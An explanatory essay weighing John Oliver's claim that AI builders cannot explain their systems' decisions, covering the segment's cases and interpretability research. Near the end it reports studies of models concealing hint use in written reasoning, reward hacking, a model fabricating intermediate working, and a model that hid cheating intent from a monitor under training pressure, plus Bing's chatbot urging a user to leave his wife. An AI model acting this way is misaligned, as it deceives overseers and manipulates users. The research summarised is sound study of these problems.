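# John Oliver's claim that not even AI's builders can explain its decisions

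## What Oliver said and where the line came from

John Oliver is a comedian who hosts *Last Week Tonight*, a satirical news programme on the American channel HBO that spends most of each episode on a single subject. In the segment *Artificial Intelligence*, which aired on 26 February 2023, he explained to a general audience what AI is, how it works and where it might be going. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, was three months old and already had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The segment also covered software that ranks job applications, a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, an image classifier misled by rulers, and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which told a reporter it loved him.

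Oliver tied several of these cases to what he called the "black box" problem. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but how it turns one into the other is hidden or beyond their understanding. His sharpest point was that the people who build such a system may understand this process no better than anyone else.

### The wording of the claim

Oliver asked viewers to consider a program that does a task "complex beyond human comprehension, teaches itself, and doesn't show its work". With such programs, he said, it may be that nobody, including the engineers and data scientists behind the algorithm, can explain "what exactly is happening inside them" or say "how it arrived at a specific result". He then compared AI to a factory that makes Slim Jims, an American dried-meat snack, saying that we know what goes in and what comes out, but the middle is a bit of a mystery.

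Oliver's claim has three premises (complexity, self-teaching and no visible working), and he said only that the situation *can* arise when all three hold. The popular version, that not even AI's builders can explain its decisions, drops both the premises and the "can", which makes it a claim about all AI at all times.

Oliver's premise about complexity makes more sense if he meant the calculation the program performs rather than the task of ranking résumés. Recruiters rank résumés every day, so the task is not beyond human comprehension, but the calculation may be. On that reading, though, the premise nearly contains the conclusion, since nobody can explain a calculation that nobody can comprehend. The claim therefore depends on evidence that the people who study these calculations cannot understand them.

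The word "exactly" also matters, because an engineer could give a fair rough account of why a program went wrong without contradicting Oliver. Later in the segment he said that working out why an AI has made a mistake "can be very difficult", which is much weaker than saying it is impossible, and that it often means going back over the information and settings people gave it. But the remedy he proposed near the end was that AI systems should be "explainable", by which he meant that we should understand "exactly how and why" an AI came up with its answers. He pointed to the rules the EU was drafting as a good start.

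### The IBM page

The line about engineers and data scientists is a quotation. The transcript on the site Scraps from the Loft puts it in quotation marks, and Oliver did not name its author aloud. The wording is almost identical to a passage in IBM's web explainer *What is explainable AI?* (2023), which has "how the AI algorithm arrived" where Oliver said "how it arrived". The word "them" in "inside them" is another sign of the borrowing. On IBM's page it refers to "these black box models" in the previous sentence, but in Oliver's sentence the only plural it can grammatically refer to is the engineers, which makes no sense.

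IBM's page is dated 29 March 2023, a month after the broadcast, but the text is older. The consultancy PMsquare reproduced the same passage, under the words "From IBM directly", in a blog post of January 2022, *AI Ethics & Explainability for IBM Analytics Practitioners*, thirteen months before Oliver went on air. His writers very probably took the line from IBM, or from somebody who had copied it from IBM.

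Explainable AI, the subject of that page, is a wide field of methods meant to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. IBM also sells it. A June 2026 copy of IBM's *What is explainable AI?* ends with an offer of a live demonstration of watsonx.governance, the company's software for managing AI models. IBM writes on the page that the black box is impossible to interpret, and a little further down that explainable AI uses techniques to ensure that each decision "can be traced and explained". It is hard to see how both could be true of the same model. A vendor has a reason to overstate both the problem and how well its product solves it, and IBM seems to have done some of each here. IBM is more careful in another explainer, *What is black box AI?*, where it writes that the creators of large language models "do not fully understand how they work".

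The quoted sentence could still be true, but viewers heard unattributed marketing copy as if it were a finding.

Oliver's own framing also closely resembles a passage in *What is explainable AI?*, a page from Red Hat, a software company that IBM owns. It says that when a model is too complex to understand "and/or doesn't show its work", no one can explain a given output. The page mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so this version came after the broadcast. Red Hat may have borrowed from Oliver, or both may have drawn on something earlier.

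### How training produces a program nobody wrote

Oliver's claim would sound absurd if it were about ordinary software, because programmers can usually explain the rules they wrote. A handwritten spam filter, for example, might send a message to the junk folder if it mentions a lottery and comes from an unknown address. If someone asks why a particular message went there, the programmer can point to the line of code responsible. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) holds that a person who writes rules by hand can explain the resulting decision in human terms, while a system that has learned from data is close to impossible to explain as a narrative.

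The systems Oliver had in mind are mostly neural networks, programs that compute their output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. A unit that receives 2 and 3, and has weights of 0.5 and −0.2, computes 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.2) = 0.4. Although this arithmetic is easy to follow, Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* explains that the patterns in the hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output, often mean nothing to a human reader.

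No programmer picks the weights. They usually start out as random numbers, and the network's first answers are worthless. Training then goes roughly like this:

1. The training code feeds in an example with a known answer, say a message that a person has marked as spam.
2. It measures how far the network's output is from that answer. This is the error.
3. For every weight, it works out whether a slight increase would make the error grow or shrink, and how steeply. This is the slope.
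4. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error: new weight = old weight − step size × slope. With a step size of 0.01 and a slope of 3, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.47.
5. It does the same with the next example, and continues through what may be millions of them.

The engineers wrote the code for these steps, but they wrote nothing about lotteries. If the finished network reacts to the word "lottery", it does so because a great many small adjustments gave it weights that produce the reaction. Training for language models, the networks behind chatbots, starts with the same procedure, using text as the example and the next word (or piece of a word) as the known answer. Their scale makes them daunting. According to Red Hat, GPT-4 performs more than 3 trillion calculations to produce a single word, though this must be an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published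 the model's size.

Oliver illustrated self-teaching with a program that learned to play Breakout, an old Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks. In the clip on Last Week Tonight, the narrator explains that the researchers told the program only to win. After 100 games it could use the bat, and after 300 it was better than a human player. After 500 it had begun to dig a tunnel up one side of the wall, so that the ball went round the top and broke many bricks from behind. Nobody had programmed this tactic; the program learned it from its results in the game instead of from labelled answers.

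"Teaches itself" is fair shorthand for this, but it leaves out how much people decide. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a philosophical paper on explainable AI, points out that developers have to choose the learning algorithm and a suitable learning environment. They also set the number and arrangement of the layers, gather the data and define what counts as success. When training ends, they can read every weight, so in that sense the system is transparent.

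(Their knowledge of the data is patchier than it sounds. Oliver mentioned an artist who searched a database used to train image generators and found photographs from her own private medical records in it. A company can hold billions of items without anybody having looked at them.)

Builders may not know why these particular weights turn a particular input into a particular answer. The effect of one weight depends on the values of many others, so reading them one at a time does not explain what the network did. *Solving the Black Box Problem* says this makes it "almost impossible" to understand or predict how the network transforms an input, even for someone who knows the individual values. TechTalks' *The dangers of trusting black-box machine learning* (2020) draws the same conclusion about engineers who have full access to a large network.

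TechTalks also describes a different kind of black box, the proprietary algorithm, whose owner keeps the details secret but may understand them well. Oliver conflated the two when he said that companies would be reluctant to open their programs to scrutiny and that "we may need to force them". Forced disclosure would address secrecy and could reveal useful facts about training data and goals. But it would not explain weights that nobody understands, because an inspector with a court order would get the same unreadable numbers the company already has.

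### Earlier versions, and the builders' own

By 2023 the claim was at least six years old. In April 2017 MIT Technology Review ran *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, which opened with an experimental car that the chip maker Nvidia had put on the roads of Monmouth County, New Jersey. The car followed no instructions from a programmer and had learned to drive by watching a human. If it one day hit a tree, according to the article, even its designers "may struggle to isolate the reason for any single action". The magazine's other headline for the piece, carried in Slashdot's *A Big Problem With AI*, dropped that qualification: "Even Its Creators Can't Explain How It Works".

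The article also distinguished deep learning from the mathematical models already helping to decide who got parole, a loan or a job, a distinction the popular version loses. It said that anyone who could get access to those models could understand their reasoning. The concern was the move to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. So whether the claim applies to a given hiring tool depends on what kind of model it uses, which the word "AI" doesn't specify.

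Joel Dudley, one of the builders in the article, was blunter than its author. He led the project behind Deep Patient, a program that proved surprisingly good at anticipating schizophrenia, which doctors find very hard to predict. He could not say how it did this. Big Medium's *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* quotes him as saying, "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work."

In December 2017, Quartz's *AI is now so complex its creators can't trust why it makes decisions* said that the programmers who built AI did not know why it made one decision over another. The same article included some evidence against such an unqualified claim. Maithra Raghu, a researcher at Google, had studied an image network that had come to associate birds with tree bark. She looked at which units became active when the network processed pictures of birds, identified the ones responding to the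 bark, and switched them off. Her work provided a partial but usable explanation from inside a network more than five years before Oliver's broadcast.

Strong and cautious versions of the claim continued to circulate. In July 2021 the technology site Built In wrote that even the researchers and programmers who create AI models "don't really understand" why the models make the decisions they do. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, a scholarly article from January 2023, said more cautiously that the designer of a machine-learning system "may not be able to understand the logic" and that not all algorithms are black boxes. Its example was AlphaGo, which beat human champions at the board game Go with moves its developers could not explain.

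Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, restated the claim in April 2025, two years after the segment. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be. He said that when such a system summarises a financial document, its makers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it picks some words over others. He borrowed his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that these systems are grown more than they are built, and compared the work to growing a plant. AI developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species and supplies the water, light and a trellis, but neither designs the exact shape that results.

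Amodei has a stake in this as well. The essay argues for more research of the kind Anthropic does, and says that the company hopes to gain a commercial advantage from being able to explain decisions. Still, an executive who says in public that his firm does not understand its own product is conceding something awkward, and I would be wrong to treat it as

 salesmanship alone. His wording is also closer to Oliver's than to the popular version, because what he denies is a precise account. The same essay reports that researchers had begun to trace some of the steps inside a model.

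Reviewers of the segment handled the point differently. Design News' *John Oliver Nails It on AI* said that the programme "got artificial intelligence right, even the scary parts", but did not specify which parts or why. Adrian Horton's recap in the Guardian, which the Last Week Tonight transcript page reproduces, included Oliver's Slim Jim factory comparison but left out the premises.

Analytics India Magazine's *John Oliver's AI Rant Continues* objected that the black-box point "isn't entirely true". It cited DeGrave and Janizek, two researchers who work on explainable AI for biology and medicine. They find out which characteristics of the input affect the result, and infer from that what is going on inside the network. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can explain anything about a neural network, but a weaker one to Oliver's claim that the engineers could not exactly explain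 the steps it takes to reach an answer. Knowing which characteristics a network responds to does not show how it gets from them to the answer.

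## What counts as an explanation, tested on the segment's examples

Someone who asks why a program made a decision, such as a woman whose job application a neural network has ranked near the bottom of the pile, may want any of four different things. In 2023, the builders of AI systems could supply some of them much more easily than others.

A full record of the arithmetic would list every multiplication and addition that turned her résumé into her score. The company could produce one if it had kept the résumé, the weights and any random numbers the program used. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll points out in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) that engineers can make any computer system reproducible in this way, even one that relies on chance. But the woman would learn almost nothing from millions of sums, and the engineers would not learn much more.

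An explanation from data and design cites the training data, the training goal or an engineering choice. In this example, the explanation might be that the company trained the network on its past hires, nearly all of them men. Builders could often give this sort of explanation in 2023, at least where they knew their own data. It explains why the network would tend to mark women down, but does not prove that this tendency affected her result.

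An explanation from inside the model would describe the steps the network took. It might show, for example, that some units responded to the name of a women's college and lowered the score. In 2023, builders mostly couldn't give this kind of explanation. Researchers had worked out how parts of some networks functioned, such as the tree-bark units that Maithra Raghu switched off, but nobody could explain whatever answer a chatbot gave in this way on demand.

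Finally, the woman may want reasons she can understand and contest, such as "you do not hold the licence this job requires". Kroll notes that we often accept justifications from human decision-makers that do not describe how they reached the decision. A company could have given its applicants such reasons in 2023 whatever software it used. But with an opaque model, it would have struggled to check that the reason it gave was the one that affected the score.

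Oliver's claim is about explanations from inside the model ("exactly what is happening inside them"), but much of his evidence is about the other kinds of explanation.

### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

A system can also be opaque for different reasons. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), identified three: the owner keeps the system secret, the people examining it lack the training to understand it, or the calculation is too complex for anyone to follow. Ignacio Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a June 2026 post for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, uses the same three causes and matches each with a remedy. If the owner keeps the system secret, someone should test the owner's excuse. If people lack the training, an expert should interpret the system for them. If the calculation is too complex, engineers often cannot say exactly why a particular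 input led to a particular output, but they can still describe the data, the error rates and the testing.

Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after an illness or injury. Managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. The company fought for years to limit what it disclosed about the tool, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents. According to the lawsuit, patients who appealed against a refusal of cover won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. Those who appealed may have had unusually strong cases, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be lower than nine in ten. The success rate of appeals was still a clear warning, and people could see it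 without understanding any of the tool's weights.

The lawyer in Oliver's segment who thought that much hiring software was illegal had a similar complaint, that "you just can't prove it" under existing American law. That is a problem of access and of law, and it would remain even if the vendors understood their products perfectly.

### Bing's declaration of love

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours talking to Bing's chatbot on the evening of 14 February 2023. He wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) that it declared "out of nowhere" that it loved him, then tried to persuade him to leave his wife.

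The transcript he published makes this look less sudden. His fifteenth message asked about the chatbot's "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide. He later pressed it, "as a friend", to keep describing its darkest urges. They quarrelled and made up. When the chatbot asked whether he trusted and liked it, he said he did. It offered to tell him a secret, and he asked for one it had never told anyone. The declaration answered his next message, his forty-fourth.

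A reasonable explanation from data and design is that a language model is trained to continue text, and many stories continue a scene like this one with a confession of love. Roose similarly suggested that the model might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his own questions had set the mood. He also quoted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who did not know why the chatbot had confessed its love. Oliver's viewers heard that Microsoft didn't know, but not that Scott had also said models drift further from reality the further a user leads them down "a hallucinatory path".

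They did not hear about Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* either, a post published on 15 February, the day before Roose's column. Microsoft wrote that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone its designers had not intended. The company said it believed there were two causes. Long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. The post covered the first week of public testing in general and described no experiment that would separate the two causes.

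Some of this fits, since forty-four messages is well past 15 and Roose had been warm and confiding. But after the chatbot declared its love, his tone changed. He told it that he was happily married, that the subject made him uncomfortable and that he would rather talk about films, and each time it went back to love. A model that only mirrored its user should have become less affectionate as he did. Confusion doesn't explain it well either, because when Roose asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him sensible advice, then returned to love two messages later. Perhaps its own earlier messages, which by then made up most of the text it was continuing, kept it on the theme.

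Microsoft could have tested such guesses by rerunning the conversation many times with one message changed. This would have shown which messages mattered. It would not have shown how the network turned them into a declaration of love, and Oliver was right that the builders could not explain that.

### The rulers

Oliver's skin-cancer example was a classifier that Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford presented in 2017, after training it on about 130,000 images. He said the researchers found it "way more likely" to label an image cancerous if there was a ruler in it. The source is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a three-page piece by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, published in a dermatology journal in 2018. The team seems to have noticed the effect while working with the classifier, without measuring it, so "way more likely" was probably stronger than the evidence supported.

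They attributed this to the data, because doctors tend to photograph a lesion beside a ruler when it worries them, so rulers turn up more often in pictures of cancer. *Interpretations are useful* (2019), which covers different networks and a different set of images, gives a rough idea of the difference, with some sort of measure appearing in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. At those rates, if 200 images in a set of 1,000 show cancer, 26 of them contain a ruler, as do 40 of the 800 benign images. An image with a ruler then has a 39% chance of showing cancer (26 out of 66), against 20% for the whole set. Training rewards a network for using any clue that good, and these networks used it.

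A better test is to show a model the same lesion with and without a ruler. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) describes test images made by pasting rulers onto photographs of lesions, and cites an earlier study by Winkler and colleagues, which found that pasted rulers had much the same effect as real ones. Ruler bias is therefore a real fault in skin-cancer models and can be tested for, although the evidence for it in the famous model is an anecdote.

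### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018 a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's recorded data from Uber and had the company play back what the sensors had registered. From this the investigators built a timeline, set out in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

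| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" several times |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Labelled her "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle again, found her in the car's path and began a one-second delay before any braking |
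| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Several design choices made this deadly. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it often treated a woman walking across the road as stationary. In emergencies, it delayed braking for a second because Uber worried about false alarms. If full braking could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

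Oliver accurately quoted the finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". He left out the probable cause the NTSB identified: the human operator, whose job was to watch the road, was looking down towards her phone. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

This is a very good explanation from data and design. Uber used it to change the software, which afterwards kept an object's history when its label changed and braked to reduce the force of a crash. But the missing allowance for jaywalkers only helps explain why the system predicted the woman's path so badly, not why it classified her as a vehicle. The timeline lists each label without the calculation behind it.

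### The hiring tools

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's". Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, reported that the company had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Amazon's own staff noticed the bias and made the tool neutral towards those terms, but they could not be sure it wouldn't find other ways to discriminate, and the company abandoned the project.

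In the other tool, the two main signs of a good employee were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Oliver said that a company discovered this about its own algorithm. But in 2018 Quartz reported, based on an employment lawyer's account, that one of his clients was considering buying a résumé-screening product and first wanted to know which factors it weighted. An audit found the name and the sport, and the client did not buy the product. The story is second-hand and names neither company, but if it is true, someone was able to list the factors that mattered most to the program before it had screened any of the client's applicants.

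Both explanations come from the tools' data and design. People found which words moved the scores, then looked for the reason in the training records. It is unclear whether either tool was a neural network.

### How many of these were black boxes

In four of the five cases, then, people found a cause without tracing a network's steps. Only Bing clearly illustrates the strong claim, and it is the only case Oliver introduced as an example of the black box. He brought in the rulers for his milder point that a mistake can be hard to explain.

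Of these four examples, only the Uber crash was a case where people found the cause too late. The ruler problem came up in research, Amazon's tool was an experiment, and the Jared problem came up in an audit before the sale.

Five anecdotes from a comedy programme cannot show how often builders find the cause of a failure. A story about rulers or lacrosse is worth retelling because somebody worked out the cause. A model that rejects the wrong people for reasons nobody can identify makes a poor anecdote, and its mistakes may never be noticed.

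### Whether "inscrutable" is an excuse

Kroll would object to the idea of an inscrutable system. Somebody chose the software for a purpose and had some grounds for thinking it adequate, so that person can be asked what the purpose was, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. Outsiders who have the inputs and outputs can measure what the system does. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that scores arrested people to help American courts decide on bail. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with outcomes and found that false predictions of rearrest were nearly twice as common for black people as for white people.

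He also imagines a lender whose model learns that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. The correlation might be strong, but good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and anyone reviewing the model properly would reject it. They would also reject the name Jared as a criterion. Kroll concedes that learned systems are generally "difficult to understand at a mechanistic level", but he argues that an owner who uses one without adequate checks has chosen not to understand it and is committing malpractice.

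This is a persuasive argument about responsibility, and the Uber crash supports it well. It is a weaker answer to Oliver, because knowing a system's purpose and error rates is not the same as knowing how it reached a particular result. Kroll's position is really that we can often do without knowing how. His method also needs a purpose definite enough to test against. Microsoft admitted that people were using Bing's chat for "social entertainment", which it had not fully foreseen, and Scott told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Kroll could fairly reply that Microsoft still chose to release the chatbot.

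A more serious problem is that a cause found afterwards does not predict the next failure. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a review of medical AI, lists the rulers alongside a melanoma model misled by surgeons' ink on the skin, a hip-fracture model that used the make of scanner, and a pneumonia model that had learned to associate the disease with portable X-ray machines. These are all the same kind of mistake, but removing every ruler from a hospital's images would not have prevented the others. *CAMEO* (2026) cites work in which skin-cancer classifiers stayed accurate after researchers had removed the lesion from the picture, so their accuracy must have come from something else in the image.

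Testing can catch such shortcuts, but usually someone has to suspect them first. Dermatologists sometimes mark lesions with purple ink, so a simple experiment in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) adds four purple dots to synthetic images of skin and measures how much the model's estimate of malignancy changes.

Looking inside the network might reduce this dependence on good guesses. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a search through the units of an image network trained on skin lesions. One unit responded to measurement scales, and the network relied on it slightly more for melanoma than for other diagnoses. Other units responded to blue sticking plasters and reddened skin. But the researchers began with a list of suspect features from earlier studies, and that list already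 included rulers.

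## What researchers can see inside a language model

A chatbot can answer almost anything, so nobody can list all the possible influences on its answers, like the rulers, and check them. Researchers would therefore like to read the steps behind an answer directly from the network.

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record the activity of every neuron (a unit in one of the model's layers), silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like. But single neurons seemed to have no consistent meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so an engineer learns very little from seeing that it is active.

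### From neurons to features

One possible cause is superposition. On this hypothesis a network has more concepts to keep track of than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers therefore look for the combinations, which they call features, and write the activity of a whole layer as a sum:

layer's activity ≈ baseline + (strength of feature 1 × its pattern) + (strength of feature 2 × its pattern) + …

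In symbols, this is **x** ≈ **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ. Here **x** lists the activity of every neuron in the layer, **b** is a fixed baseline, **d**ᵢ is the pattern of neurons that makes up feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activity (3, 4) and a baseline of zero, and there are three features with patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity equals the first feature at strength 3 plus the second at strength 4. It also equals the third feature alone at strength 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Such ambiguity is unavoidable when features outnumber neurons. The method handles it by favoring a low total strength, which usually means few active features. Here it would choose the third feature, with a total of 5 instead of 7. The method assumes that any one passage of text involves only a few of the concepts a model has learned.

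To find the patterns in a real layer, Bricken and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on 8 billion samples of the layer's activity. Training rewarded it for reproducing each sample and penalised it when the total strength of the features it used was high. The version they studied most closely represented the activity of 512 neurons using 4,096 features. The researchers didn't specify which concepts to find, but worked out afterwards what the features meant, partly by reading the passages that activated them. They took no position on whether a model is really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

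### From features to an attribution graph

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace those connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features affect one another as the model produces a single word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical details.

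One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The method goes like this:

1. The researchers train a replacement model. It keeps the original's attention layers, which move information from one word to another, but uses 30 million features in place of the neurons in the other layers. Training pushes the features to reproduce what those layers put out, with only a few active at a time.
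2. They fit the replacement to the prompt. They copy over the original's attention patterns and add a correction wherever the replacement's numbers are off. For this one prompt, the two models now give identical outputs.
3. They calculate how much each active feature pushes each later one: contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection. If a "Dallas" feature has strength 2 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.
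4. They prune the result, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the items in the graph and loses about a fifth of the behaviour it explained. The researchers then label what remains and group features with similar meanings.
5. They return to the original model, suppress a group of features and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

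The Dallas graph contained a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and then from "Texas" and "capital" to Austin. It also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento".

The last step is essential because a replacement can give the right output by a different method than the original, or give the wrong output. Ameisen and colleagues tested an uncorrected replacement for a smaller language model on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases. It chose the same next word as the original only half the time.

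### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other determines the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths point to 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

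The feature that combines a 6 and a 9 also turned up in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that combines a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this is good evidence that they labeled the feature correctly.

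This explanation comes from inside the model, and an experiment supports it. Oliver said that the engineers might be unable to give such an explanation, and in early 2023 they could not have given this one for a commercial chatbot.

### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is their own rough judgement about prompts they chose, so it doesn't mean anyone can explain a quarter of what Claude writes. They say that even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

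The biggest omission from the March 2025 graphs is attention. They include the information that attention moves between words, but not why it moves that information. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Claude answered "B" because a feature had marked B as the correct option, but not how Claude had identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the graphs to cover some of this.

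Nobody can interpret the corrections in step 2, which leaves another gap. When the researchers gave Claude a malware request with its letters scrambled, nearly everything in that part of the graph was a correction, and they couldn't trace why the model had refused.

The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can cause an answer. Claude has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are on by default, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why Claude invented a fact, a researcher would need to know what had switched these features off, and would have to think to add them to the graph.

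The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first concluded from sample passages that a feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a 6 and a 9. Because the task was addition, they could find such mistakes by running all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They point out that features connected with refusing a request must be much harder to tell apart, and there is no complete list of requests to test them on.

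A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to check it. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* made the tools available to outsiders, but the work is still not automatic. Each graph covers only one word or piece of a word, so Bing's declaration of love, which followed forty-four messages from Roose, would be far harder to explain than a sum.

### Whether AI shows its work

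One of Oliver's premises was that the program "doesn't show its work". That description is out of date, because many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the written reasoning matched what happened inside the model, it would resolve much of his complaint.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Claude's reply was partly right, because one path does combine the 6 and the 9, but it described the method taught in schools instead of the one Claude had used.

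The researchers' explanation is that Claude learned to do sums and to explain them as separate skills. Training adjusted its weights until it got sums right, and it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text. Nothing required its explanations to describe how it actually does the sums.

Claude gave that account after answering, whereas a reasoning model writes its working first and then uses it as part of its input. This should make the working more informative, and sometimes it must, because a long calculation can depend on results the model has written down. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which Claude worked backward from the answer it was supposed to reach and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it.

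Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported a larger test. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model changed to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether it disclosed this in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks with a built-in way to cheat. It learned to cheat more than 99% of the time, but on most of the tasks it mentioned the trick less than 2% of the time.

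These tests probably show written reasoning at close to its worst, because a model can follow a hint without mentioning it. The reasoning could still be a useful warning sign when it does mention a shortcut.

Developers can easily make a model's written reasoning less reliable as a warning sign of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training when its written reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat. Under enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but hid its intent. The researchers advise developers against strongly penalising written reasoning in this way.

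### The dispute over neurons

By October 2026 researchers were also arguing about whether they had ever needed features. Nick Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence and that most neurons make sense as they are. He used to believe the opposite. He helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI, where a project he started found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of a model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

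His new estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. The audits count "poles", which seem to be a neuron's positive and negative activity taken separately. Roughly 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He credits the difference to better tools and newer models.

Cammarata thinks that many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things only because researchers see them after they have grown. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the letters and the phrase were unrelated. He has a similar explanation for the field's most famous example, a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026),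 which summarises MIT Technology Review's article *"We were looking at it wrong"*, he found that it was responding to a V shape common to both.

He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include. Goodfire followed it on 10 November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that neurons are sparse, that people can describe them concisely and that their behaviour is predictable. It reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) was impressed by the work but noted that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to models whose designs are secret.

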